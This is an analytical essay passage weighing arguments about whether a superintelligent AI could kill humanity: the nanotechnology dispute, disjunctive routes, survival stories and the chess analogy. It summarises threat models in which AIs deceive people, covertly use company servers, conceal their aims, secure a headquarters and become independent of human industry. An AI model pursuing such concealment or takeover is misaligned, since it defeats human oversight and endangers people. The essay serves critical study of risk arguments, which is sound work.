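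Yudkowsky had good reason to broaden his claim, so it would be unfair to treat the change of wording as only an escape from titotal's criticism. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Drexler had regarded diamond as a deliberately difficult test case and expected nanofactories made of weaker materials to come first. If so, the failure with diamond is little evidence about whether another material would work. A broader claim is more likely to be true but harder to check, and this one was so broad that, read literally, it didn't exclude existing bacteria.

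Muireall, a commenter on titotal's original article, pointed out that a proponent who abandons diamondoid gives up its supposed advantage, which is that stiff parts could work predictably and with atomic precision. Softer machines would behave more like living cells, where each step succeeds only some of the time and the system needs ways to repair and recycle its parts. Designing them might be no easier. A proponent who drops the stiff material because nobody can make it therefore can't assume that softer machines would perform as well.

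Critics can misuse examples too, by rebutting a design that nobody proposed. *Grey goo is unlikely*, another LessWrong critique of self-replicating nanomachines, mentions a complaint that the chemist Richard Smalley did this to Drexler by making up an unworkable approach and arguing against it. The critique avoids this problem by examining, one at a time, the features that are supposed to make nanomachines superior to living cells. An objection to one of those features applies to every design that relies on it, so a proponent can't escape the objection by renaming the machine.

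### Why a pandemic is not a substitute

One participant in the later dispute thought that exotic materials confused people and put them off, and suggested talking about a rapid series of engineered pandemics instead. Pandemics would take much less imagination to picture, since they require little beyond existing biology. The participant added that any specific scenario is only one option among many.

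Yudkowsky could have accepted the suggestion if nanotechnology had been only a placeholder, but he wrote that pandemics "aren't a locally valid substitute step in my own larger argument". People run the power stations and make the chips that an AI depends on. An AI that killed them all would soon stop working, so it has no reason to kill them until it has its own manufacturing. Yudkowsky instead suggested that a superintelligence might take over algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight, and use them to build computers. He also worried that talk of pandemics would make people think of films in which the humans fight back.

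In Yudkowsky's argument, the AI therefore uses nanotechnology both to kill people and to end its dependence on human industry. A pandemic might also kill people, but it can't end that dependence, which the AI must do first.

This also helps with a disagreement in the earlier LessWrong thread. One commenter said nanotechnology was essential to the story in which an AI kills everyone with no warning and no sign of preparation. A sufficiently smart AI could quickly build its own computers if self-copying nanofactories were possible and didn't take a long series of slow experiments to develop, but probably not otherwise. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky often says nanotechnology isn't essential. They may both have been right, because the claim that everyone dies suddenly, without warning, depends on the AI having a fast way to become independent, while the claim that everyone eventually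 dies is compatible with a slow one.

Several people then offered substitutes that would give the AI some way to keep running.

| Proposed route | What keeps the AI's hardware running | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying nanomachines | The machines build new computers and power them | Humans could die suddenly, with little or no warning |
| Pandemics alone | Nothing, once the people who maintain it are dead | The step to independence is missing |
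| Pandemics and existing robots | Robots look after the surviving equipment | The AI must make more equipment before the old equipment wears out |
| Pandemics that leave a small human workforce | The survivors, until the AI can replace them | Extinction comes later, and the AI has to control the survivors |
| Robot factories that people build willingly | The factories, once they can run without people | The AI needs more time, and its preparations are in plain sight |

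Yudkowsky objected to the version with existing robots, writing that a moderately smart AI could not use today's robots to recover if the world economy collapsed. The participant who had suggested it answered that most of the economy exists to feed, house and entertain people, and that an AI could do without that part and would only have to keep its own computers going long enough to build something better. The participant admitted not knowing how quickly the hardware in data centres wears out, how much power the AI would need, or how hard the power stations would be to run.

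Yudkowsky then said he expected an actual superintelligence, as opposed to a moderately smart AI, to be able to rebuild with existing robots. This was a large concession to the other side's scenario, because it meant he thought an AI could become independent without any new kind of nanomachine. But neither of them worked out how long the equipment would last or how long the rebuilding would take. Yudkowsky assumed a more capable AI instead, which is legitimate in an argument about superintelligence but leaves an engineer very little to check.

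The robot factories would change the conclusion the most. In another discussion, a commenter who expected them to work thought that an AI with no faster option would behave very well at first. It would befriend everyone and tell investors and governments how wonderful robotic factories could be. People would find out whether it was really on their side only when the factories could run without them. The danger remains, but people would have years in which they might notice something wrong. The commenter thought they might get two or three chances to correct their mistakes if the AI were only slightly superhuman. Someone who replaces nanomachines with robot factories can still argue for extinction, but has to drop the claim that everyone would suddenly fall over dead.

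### The hydra and the aeroplane

A questioner on LessWrong made the general complaint after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some related papers. The questioner found no single line of argument in them, only a list of possibilities that all ended in something like extinction. To the questioner, disproving one of these paths was like chopping off a hydra's head, because another would appear and no amount of evidence against the theory would ever be enough.

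The questioner was complaining about the many roads to superintelligence as well as the many ways it might end in extinction. Applied only to methods of killing, the complaint is that critics are playing whack-a-mole, and the nanotechnology dispute gives them good grounds for it. A proponent can suggest an example in a paragraph, but to check this one, titotal had to read through a field of research and correspond with the only person who had led experiments in it. Until it was criticised, the example made the danger feel concrete and drew on the authority of real science. When titotal criticised it, several people replied that it had never mattered, and Yudkowsky moved to a description that was harder to check. If that happens every time, proponents benefit from each example and lose nothing when it fails, and a critic would be foolish to spend months on the next one.

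Examples that nobody has examined may also fail. Jessica Wen, who studied materials science, commented that she would be surprised if Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example were the only proposed threat that turned out to be very unlikely for engineering reasons, and she asked for similar studies of the others. Kokotajlo also wanted those studies but told her that she was drawing the wrong lesson. He said that Yudkowsky had been an amateur guessing how to build nanotechnology, and that the failure of his first guess was very little evidence about what a million superintelligences could do in a year. That answer is reasonable if Yudkowsky was only guessing, but it is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's statement that detailed analysis had established a lower bound.

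Richard Kennaway replied to the questioner that an aeroplane can go wrong in many ways, and that if engineers prevent a fatal defect in one place, there could still be one in another. He asked whether that made safety engineering an unfalsifiable theory.

There is nothing dishonest about listing several ways AI could kill us. An engineer who warns that a wing might crack and then, after someone strengthens it, that a fuel line might leak hasn't changed the argument, because both faults were possible all along. We also wouldn't let passengers board a new kind of aeroplane just because its critics couldn't say which part would break. A superintelligence might be worse than a faulty aeroplane in one respect, because unlike a crack in a wing, it could look for the place where it would do the most damage.

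But aeroplane engineers have advantages that people arguing about AI lack. They can test a wing until it breaks. When a fault turns out to be impossible, they cross it off and don't describe it again under another name. They also have records of millions of flights, so years of safe landings can refute a claim that a certain model is bound to crash. And engineers don't usually predict a crash just because an aeroplane has many parts that might fail, since they would need to know how likely the failures were. Kennaway's reply defends caution and long lists well, but it doesn't support any particular probability of extinction.

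Lukas Gloor, one of several people who replied to the questioner, wrote that unless the list of scenarios is infinite, a critic can consider the evidence against each in turn and should eventually be able to say so if all of them are implausible. This would answer the hydra complaint if proponents kept to a fixed list. They usually don't, because they think the most likely method is one nobody has thought of. For the reason Popper gave, no number of failed examples can disprove the claim that some method exists. The questioner came to accept that evidence could make each possibility less probable without strictly disproving it, which is a better way to treat the individual examples than requiring strict disproof.

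### When a substitution is fair

Proponents are entitled to call an example a placeholder only if the conclusion still follows when we remove the example from the argument without replacing it.

If the argument still stands without the example, the example was only an illustration. The proponent can drop it without replacing it, although anyone persuaded by its vividness should become a little less confident. The diamond in "diamondoid bacteria" is close to being only an illustration. Kokotajlo's argument needed some powerful technology but hardly depended on the material, as his 5% shows.

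If the conclusion no longer follows without the example, the argument relied on it for a step, and the proponent has to find another example that supports the same step. In Yudkowsky's argument, that step is the AI quickly becoming independent of human industry. The proponent therefore has to explain how the AI would quickly get power, chips and repairs without people. The substitute should also assume an AI of the same ability, since one only slightly better than human engineers may be unable to do what a far more capable one could. If the substitute is slower or easier to notice, it may still support a conclusion, but the proponent has to change the conclusion to match.

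Proponents also must not credit one example with the strengths of another. Pandemics are easy to believe in because they have happened. Self-copying nanomachines would make an AI independent very quickly, but nobody knows how to build them. If a proponent answers doubts about nanomachines by pointing to pandemics, and doubts about how the AI would survive a pandemic by pointing to nanomachines, neither doubt has been resolved. A proponent can legitimately combine a pandemic with robotic rebuilding, but then both parts of the plan have to work, and the proponent must defend both.

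By this standard, Yudkowsky handled pandemics well. He rejected a substitute that would have made his case easier for people to accept, and gave the correct reason. He did less well with "covalently bonded", because the phrase removed the feature critics had questioned and he didn't say until later which other feature would give the machines their advantage, namely that they would be much stronger than biological machines. But titotal had started by asking whether anyone could make them, and renaming them doesn't help answer that. The commenters who said titotal's finding left AI risk untouched were right about the broad claim that an AI could find some way to kill everyone. They were wrong if they also meant the claim that it could do so suddenly and without warning, because nobody in these exchanges showed that another route would be as fast.

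Critics have to pass the same test. Refuting an example that a step in the argument depends on shows that the step needs a new defence, not that it is false. titotal was careful to claim only to have investigated one method. Emile Torres, a critic of the movement around AI risk, was less careful. According to titotal, Torres cited the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss the risk altogether, which would make sense only if the whole case depended on that phrase.

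A critic can also unfairly substitute a weaker AI for the one in the argument. Most of titotal's evidence is about what human scientists achieved with modest funding, and the sixty-year estimate is for research at the current rate. Neither is an estimate of what a superintelligence could do, and titotal did not claim otherwise. The claim that best applies to a superintelligence is that experiments take time and somebody has to build the laboratory. A proponent of the sudden version of the extinction argument has to explain how the AI would get around that, whatever its machines are made of.

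## The reply that many routes lead to extinction

The extinction argument needs only one workable route, so if a critic refutes one, a proponent can point to the others. Adding another route can raise the probability of extinction but never lower it.

That is true of any disjunctive argument, but the strength of this reply depends on which routes it lists and whether they could all fail for the same reason.

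### Ways to kill, ways to gain power and ways to fail

People who call AI risk disjunctive may be thinking of ways to kill everyone, ways an AI could gain power, or ways AI safety efforts could fail. They often don't distinguish between these, but only a list of ways to kill everyone directly supports the claim that some route leads to extinction.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes ways AIs could gain power. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs about as capable as humans coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He estimates that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, before the AIs earned any money to buy more computers.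 They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises. They might pretend to do a company's work while using its servers for their own purposes. If people had already put them in charge of military equipment, they might turn it against its owners.

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still doubt that AIs could kill every human.

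Kaj Sotala's lists are also mostly about power. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), he describes four ways AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. He points out that these can occur together, since an AI that had gradually become powerful might later find a way to become much more powerful. His later book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds alternatives for when an AI might turn against humanity, how it might become dangerously capable, how it might acquire autonomy and how many AIs there might be.

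Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also includes catastrophes short of extinction, defining a "major strategic advantage" as enough of an advantage to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that acted too early and killed "merely" hundreds of millions of people would count. More scenarios meet this standard than would end in extinction, so a proponent can't use the number of scenarios as evidence that everyone would die.

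Nate Soares called AI ruin disjunctive in a different sense in 2022, arguing that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. These include solving the technical problems, running AI projects well and coordinating across the world, although great success at one might make up for failure at another. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* later took up this argument. Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

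Soares lists ways people could fail to make AI safe, not ways an AI could kill anyone. Even if people failed in every way he lists and built a superintelligence that wanted them gone, we would still have to ask what it could do to get rid of them. A reader made this objection under Soares's post, complaining that he treated an early rogue AI's victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise. A reply gave separate reasons for expecting such an AI to win. Those reasons were needed because the list supports the second step of the extinction argument, that the AI would have dangerous goals, and the reader was asking about the third.

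### How much five routes add

If routes succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first route works, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance of working. Each has an 80% chance of failing, so the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 67%, even though each is unlikely to work. If a critic proves, perhaps after months of work, that one route is impossible, the chance that at least one of the other four works is still 59%, only eight percentage points lower.

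A long list does not guarantee a high total, however. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give less than 10%.

Independence is also a strong assumption. Suppose instead that all five routes need the same condition, which has a 25% chance of holding, and that each route has an 80% chance of working if it does. Each route still has a 20% chance of working (80% of 25%), so an expert who assessed them one at a time would give the same figures as before. But the chance that at least one works is now just under 25%, because none can work unless the condition holds, and at least one almost certainly will if it does. Adding more routes that need the same condition could not raise the total above 25%.

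A condition like this is a shared prerequisite. It makes refuting a single route even less effective if that route fails for a reason of its own, such as needing a material that nobody can make, because the other four routes would still give a probability of almost exactly 25%. But a critic who refutes the prerequisite rules out all five routes.

Sometimes people learn that a route doesn't work without learning why. In the example, that route works in 20 cases out of 100, so they can rule those 20 out. The prerequisite holds in only five of the remaining 80, so the chance that any route works falls from 25% to about 6%. A proponent who says the failed route was only one of many therefore needs a reason to think that whatever stopped it wouldn't stop the others.

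| What people learn | Five independent routes | Five routes with a shared prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 67% | 25% |
| One route fails for a reason of its own | 59% | 25% |
| One route fails, and nobody knows why | 59% | 6% |
| The prerequisite doesn't hold | Does not apply | 0% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones, but they illustrate which routes are worth adding to a list. A sixth route that needed the same prerequisite would add almost nothing to the 25%, but one that didn't need it would raise the total to about 32%, even with only a 10% chance of working.

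Soares recognised a similar limit on his own argument. He agreed that the things that must go right are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. Listing more problems could therefore never push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about that competence. MIRI's article also sympathises with the worry that one unnoticed mistake could spoil many arguments for doom at once, though it concludes that the outlook is still extremely dire. Five routes one person thought of may all depend on the same mistaken belief about what intelligence can do.

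### What the routes have in common

Michael Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that his team at RAND examined very different extinction threats and found that an AI would need the same four things for all of them. It would have to make extinction its objective, control the physical systems involved (such as weapons or factories), both persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and keep operating without human support. The team concluded that an AI that lacked any of these would fail, but thought that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

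The objective belongs to the second step of the extinction argument, and the other three may be prerequisites for routes to extinction. Vermeer gives no probabilities for them. If each had a 70% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the routes that need all three would together have at most about a 34% chance of success, however many there were.

An AI would need to keep operating without people because the last survivors are the hardest to kill. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The central question in the dispute over nanotechnology was also whether an AI could manage without human industry. Not every route strictly requires this independence, since an AI that was indifferent to its own survival, or made a mistake, might destroy the people it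 depended on. But proponents usually describe an AI that aims to outlast its victims, and that AI would need to be independent.

The ways Karnofsky suggests AIs could gain power also share a prerequisite. If it became obvious what the AIs were doing, people could attack or shut down the places that held most of the servers. He therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run computers, do research and build equipment. He suggests several ways to get one, and adds that the AIs could combine these or spread themselves over many sites. A critic would weaken the argument more by showing that AIs could not secure such a place than by ruling out any particular weapon they might build there. His argument also assumes that the AIs would coordinate, and he relies on this to answer the objection that AIs belonging to different companies and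 governments would keep one another in check.

Many routes also require the AI to act before people's defences adapt. In an online debate about Yudkowsky's nanotechnology story, a critic argued that earlier inventions would have transformed the world by the time AIs could build such machines. People would have seen the danger coming, and the technology would have spread through society instead of belonging to one laboratory's AI. The critic's suggestion that some people might by then have uploaded their minds to computers, and so have no bodies for a virus to infect, is very speculative. But the general argument applies to every route that works only against unprepared people. It is weaker if AI progress is so fast that the earlier inventions arrive only weeks before the dangerous one.

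Trying several methods at once, as MIRI's researchers suggest a superintelligence could, wouldn't get around this. If people caught one attempt early enough, they might shut down the computers behind all of them.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that the only prerequisite that matters is humans losing control, and that the method of killing is then a detail. It says past genocides show that killing a population is easy even with simple technology, and that the AI would be in no hurry, since it might have billions of years. On this view, proponents don't need a long list of ways to kill, because almost any would work.

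A commenter objected that losing control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at wiping people out, and that RAND had deliberately studied only methods of extinction. The point about nuclear weapons is true of a single war, but an AI that had permanently taken over could try again or use another method. The stronger objection is that the Existential Risk Observatory assumes the hard part, which is an AI taking control. If control makes killing easy, the argument depends on whether an AI could get it, and Karnofsky's and Sotala's lists are the ones that address this.

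### What lists do to people's judgment

Most people who hear a list of dangers form an impression of the risk instead of multiplying probabilities. Psychologists have found that this impression depends heavily on how the list divides up the dangers.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, studied diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. In one experiment, they showed experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included a weak battery, a faulty ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the main branches.

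Leaving a cause off a diagram doesn't make it rarer, so the second group should have put the missing cases under "all other problems". For example, if the first group had assigned 30 cases to the three branches, the second group's figure for other problems should have been about 30 higher. But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were quite insensitive to what the diagram left out. Presenting a branch as two separate branches also made it seem more important.

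In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed a general explanation of how descriptions affect judgments of probability. Their experiments confirmed that people think a possibility more probable when the cases it includes are spelled out, and less probable when the alternatives are. For instance, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

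People might reasonably take the longer description as a hint from the researchers. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The researchers hadn't chosen the digit, so it couldn't be a hint, but the estimates for all the digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

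Both sides of the extinction debate should worry about these results. After a critic refutes the best-known routes, listeners will probably give too little weight to methods nobody has thought of, which are like the branches missing from the mechanics' tree. But when a proponent lists pandemics, nanomachines, hijacked weapons and robot factories, listeners will probably become more confident than the list justifies. Dividing "pandemics" into viruses and bacteria might make them more confident still, even though it gives them no new reason to be.

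Adding examples can also make an event seem less probable. Hadjichristidis and colleagues reported in 1999 that this happens when people find the examples unlikely. A proponent who gives self-copying diamond machines as an example of "some method" may therefore make the general claim sound less probable than if they had given no example.

None of this establishes how much weight unknown methods deserve. We can compare the mechanics' estimates with a garage's records, but we have no records of what superintelligences do. A sensible precaution is to write down how likely it is that some route leads to extinction before reading any list of routes, and then change that estimate only for routes or obstacles one had not already considered.

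### Asking critics how humanity survives

A list of routes can also support the case for survival. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) observe that the natural response to a story about AI destroying humanity is to call it speculative. They therefore ask people who doubt the danger to explain how humanity will survive, and argue that those stories may be just as speculative.

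They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, which they think could happen in four main ways.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | The main difficulty, according to Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI is improving quickly, with a great deal of talent and money behind it |
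| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world would have to agree, though each country and company would gain by continuing |
| Alignment | Powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | AIs would compete with people for resources and resist human plans to control them |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs | Safety measures are never perfect, and small risks add up over thousands of years |

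Cappelen and colleagues compare the situation to tossing up to four coins, some of them biased, and stopping at the first heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. They estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each survival story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

Someone who gives every story a 90% chance of success gets a one in 10,000 chance of destruction. With 50% for each story the result is 6.25%, and with 10% it is about 66%. A person who gives alignment 50%, oversight 40%, a ban 20% and a technical barrier 10% gets 21.6%. The results are very sensitive to these choices, since raising each story's chance from 10% to 90% divides the probability of destruction by 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and report a range of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be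 about 32% (0.75 to the fourth power).

They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". To show how hard it is to reach a lower estimate, they imagine someone who is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful. To keep the risk below 5%, that person must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI did become that powerful.

In this model, any one of the four stories is enough for survival, whereas in Soares's, many things have to go right. The two can be partly reconciled, since a successful ban or system of oversight would also require many things to go right. But the contrast shows how much the estimated risk depends on how the possibilities are described. Adding a fifth survival story can only lower the probability of destruction, just as adding another route to destruction can only raise it. Survival stories can also share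 a prerequisite. For example, a ban and reliable oversight both need competent governments, so a failure of one should make us less confident in the other.

Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that they will not analyse exactly how AI would destroy humanity, whether by military weapons, a virus or some other means. They define extremely powerful AI as AI with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so by definition it has some means of doing so. If even a superintelligence had no way of killing everyone, as a critic might think, their taxonomy would have to classify this as a technical plateau. But most of their case against a technical plateau is about whether AI will keep getting more intelligent. They come closer to addressing whether AI could kill everyone when they imagine millions of human-level AIs controlling large parts of the economy and weapons systems.

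Their 5% also covers more than extinction by misaligned AI. They look ahead a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction. They also include disasters that terrorists cause by misusing AI. Someone could accept their estimate and still think it very unlikely that a misaligned AI would kill everyone.

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, a commentary on the paper in the same journal, Leonard Dung points out that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. For instance, there might be many superintelligent AIs, most of them misaligned but each unable to take over because the others would stop it. This could happen even if nobody oversaw them in any ordinary sense. If the method leaves out some survival stories, it overestimates the danger, so it gives only an upper bound. Dung says adding a story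 called "anything else" wouldn't help, because people can't estimate the probability of scenarios they have no concrete idea of.

The same objection applies to proponents who put a high probability on methods nobody has thought of. Dung recommends using both approaches. Arguments that describe particular ways AI could destroy humanity leave some out, so they give a lower bound on the probability of extinction. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong. People can run this test today, though it can only detect estimates that contradict each other, not ones that are consistent but mistaken.

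In their responses to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it with estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons not to, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. They say the list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it. This comparison is too reassuring, because people know why others miss parties from having seen it happen many times, and they have no such experience of humanity surviving a superintelligence. Even mechanics, who know cars at least as well as most people know parties, paid too little attention to what the fault tree left out.

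Another commentator, Rory Svarc, objected that AIs whose goals conflict with humanity's need not destroy it, since countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues replied that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power, and that humans might not be able to deter a superintelligence. Here they assume that the superintelligence would have some way to win, which critics of the third step dispute.

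Asking for a survival story is a fair response to a critic who is sure that nothing will go wrong, but it doesn't make the extinction argument true by default. Dung argues that neither side may treat its view as the default and that each should be confident only if it has strong arguments. A critic who answers that someone will find a way to stop the AI is claiming that some working defence exists, and nobody could refute that claim by showing that ten particular defences fail.

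### Policies for an unnamed route

Even if a list of routes makes extinction probable, it may not tell a government what to do. Kaj Sotala faced this difficulty when a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Some conceptual highlights* asked about ways to reduce the risk. He suggested that regulation might help if many companies came to use early forms of general AI to run their daily business, but added that this assumed a specific scenario and that even then the details would matter.

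A policy that protects against one danger can make another worse. Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, considers several ways AI could turn out very badly. The risk of misuse is a reason to restrict advanced models to governments and trusted users, while the risk that a few people seize power is a reason to distribute them widely. Barak wants safety restrictions narrowly tailored to specific, measurable risks, which rules out broad restrictions aimed at a method nobody can describe.

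Commenters in another online discussion found a similar conflict between preparing for a fast takeover and preparing for a slow one. If an AI could become independent and overpower everyone within weeks, people would have to prevent the takeover before it started, perhaps by pausing AI development. If a dictator gained power with an AI's help, other countries might want their own AI-built weapons, which a pause would deny them. If people slowly became irrelevant, they would need trustworthy AI assistants and secure property rights. One commenter thought that the measures that would help against a sudden takeover hardly overlapped with those for a gradual one.

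Cappelen and colleagues argue that even different ways of surviving can conflict. They imagine that in 2030 safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the accident might have led to a ban. They don't recommend causing accidents or allowing any particular one, but they suggest preparing to use accidents that occur to win support for a ban. People who hope to survive through oversight would instead concentrate on preventing accidents.

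Vermeer's recommendations follow from the routes his team studied. He proposes fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the chemicals that heat the planet most and better surveillance for pandemics. These would all be useful even if AI posed no threat. He also supports research on AI safety, but opposes shutting AI development down, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. But measures against particular routes would do little against a method that nobody has named.

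Proponents can answer that governments don't need to know the route to extinction to choose a policy, as long as the policy prevents something that every route requires. A ban on building superintelligence would block all of them, including any that no human could think of. Keeping AI from acquiring computers and factories outside human control would block every route that needs a secure headquarters.

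However, a broad policy sacrifices more than a narrow one. Pandemic surveillance would be worth having even if the claim that some route leads to extinction were false, but a ban on superintelligence would give up any benefits the technology might have brought. A government would therefore want better evidence before adopting the ban, and a long list of routes is poor evidence if they all share a doubtful prerequisite.

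## The chess argument for predicting an outcome without its method

Proponents also argue that an outcome can be predicted without knowing the method. Someone playing a strong chess program can't say what moves it will make or which piece will deliver checkmate, but can be very confident that it will win. If a superintelligence would outclass humanity in the same way, being unable to say how it would kill everyone is no reason to expect that people would survive.

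### From Kasparov to Stockfish

Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*. He could predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, no better than that of a weaker grandmaster he called Mr. G. For either player, he would guess the best move he could find. He then asked whether his belief that Kasparov was the better player was only disguised ignorance, and answered that it predicts how the game will end. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief, so it is falsifiable even though it doesn't specify any moves.

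His other example was a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up. To predict that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote about AI alignment, named the idea after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence, an editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. For example, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict its moves, you could play as well as it did by making those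 moves yourself.

A reader objected that a person could predict every move by working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long to be useful, and the principle is about what people can foresee without a machine's help. The principle also does not apply to noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains where confidence in the result comes from. Suppose you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in each position of a chess game. An imaginary program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue probably means that it found something you missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.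 Your confidence that Deep Blue will win therefore comes from knowing how it chooses its moves, which doesn't require being able to predict them.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a newer program, Stockfish 17, as their example on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a philosopher might find the situation puzzling, because the rules of chess are fully known and the result follows from the moves. They answer that nobody, including Stockfish, can work out everything the rules imply, and that a better player knows more of what they imply. They then apply the same reasoning to AIs that steer events in the real world.

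### What the air conditioner adds

When Chris Anderson asked Yudkowsky for a method at TED, Yudkowsky mentioned sending an air conditioner back to the eleventh century. This example makes a different point from the chess comparison. *Strong uncontainability* gives a fuller version, set in the tenth century. People then could have suggested cooling a house by building it in a colder place or diverting a stream through the living room. But even if someone had happened to imagine the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they couldn't have recognised it as a solution without knowing the physics.

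A beginner at chess knows all the rules and can see that the program's moves are legal, but the air conditioner example suggests that a superintelligence might use rules of nature that people haven't discovered. If so, a panel of experts could examine a workable route to extinction and reject it. This is a good reason to give less weight to failed searches for such a route.

The example of cooling a house is a much weaker reason to predict extinction, because whoever chose it knew that people had later solved the problem. *Strong uncontainability* also gives an opposite example: chemists know enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, could turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents. Someone in the tenth century who predicted that cleverer people would eventually do both, by methods nobody could yet imagine, would have been right only about the house. The comparison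 doesn't show whether killing everyone is more like cooling a house or making gold from lead with reagents.

### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players can put a number on their confidence because they have Elo ratings, which summarise how well each player has done against others. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

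A win scores one point and a draw half a point. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. The stronger player's expected score is about 0.76 with a rating gap of 200 points, about 0.91 with a gap of 400, and 0.99 with a gap of 800.

The gap between people and chess programs is much larger than that. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal estimated their own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish 14's at 3,549. The formula gives titotal an expected score of about one in 1.3 million. titotal called such estimates crude for very large gaps and thought the real chance was probably even lower, perhaps the chance of stumbling on a bug.

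A player with an expected score of 0.99 can still lose occasionally. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) reports that Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, defeated Andrey Esipenko at the Asian Esports Chess Cup after Esipenko missed several strong attacking chances. Against a player rated 2,700, the usual threshold for a "super-grandmaster", someone rated 1,858 has an expected score of a little under 1%, so a few upsets in a thousand such games would be normal.

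The formula contains only the rating gap, but a forecast made with it also relies on other facts about chess. The rules are fixed, so neither player can add a piece or leave the board. Both players are trying to win, and everyone agrees on what a win is. They start with equal forces, though White has a small advantage from moving first. The ratings come from thousands of recorded games, which have also shown how often players with a given rating advantage win.

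No superintelligence has been in a conflict with humanity, so there are no results from which to calculate the rating gap d in the formula. Proponents can reasonably say that the gap would be enormous, but that is a judgment about how much intelligence matters in such a conflict, and it can't be derived from chess results.

### Barnett's questions about the game

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, had already complained in 2024 that MIRI made no predictions that others could use to test its view. When someone asked why the Stockfish example didn't persuade him, he replied that its assumptions were too unclear to assess, and asked what game people were supposed to be playing against the AI.

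He asked why the game should be zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. MIRI answers that people use resources that an AI could put to other uses. That is a reason to expect conflict, but few real conflicts are zero-sum. Two countries can both lose a war, and both can do better by making a deal. Proponents may reply that an AI with an overwhelming advantage would not need a deal. They would then have to show that the advantage is overwhelming, which they wanted the chess comparison to establish.

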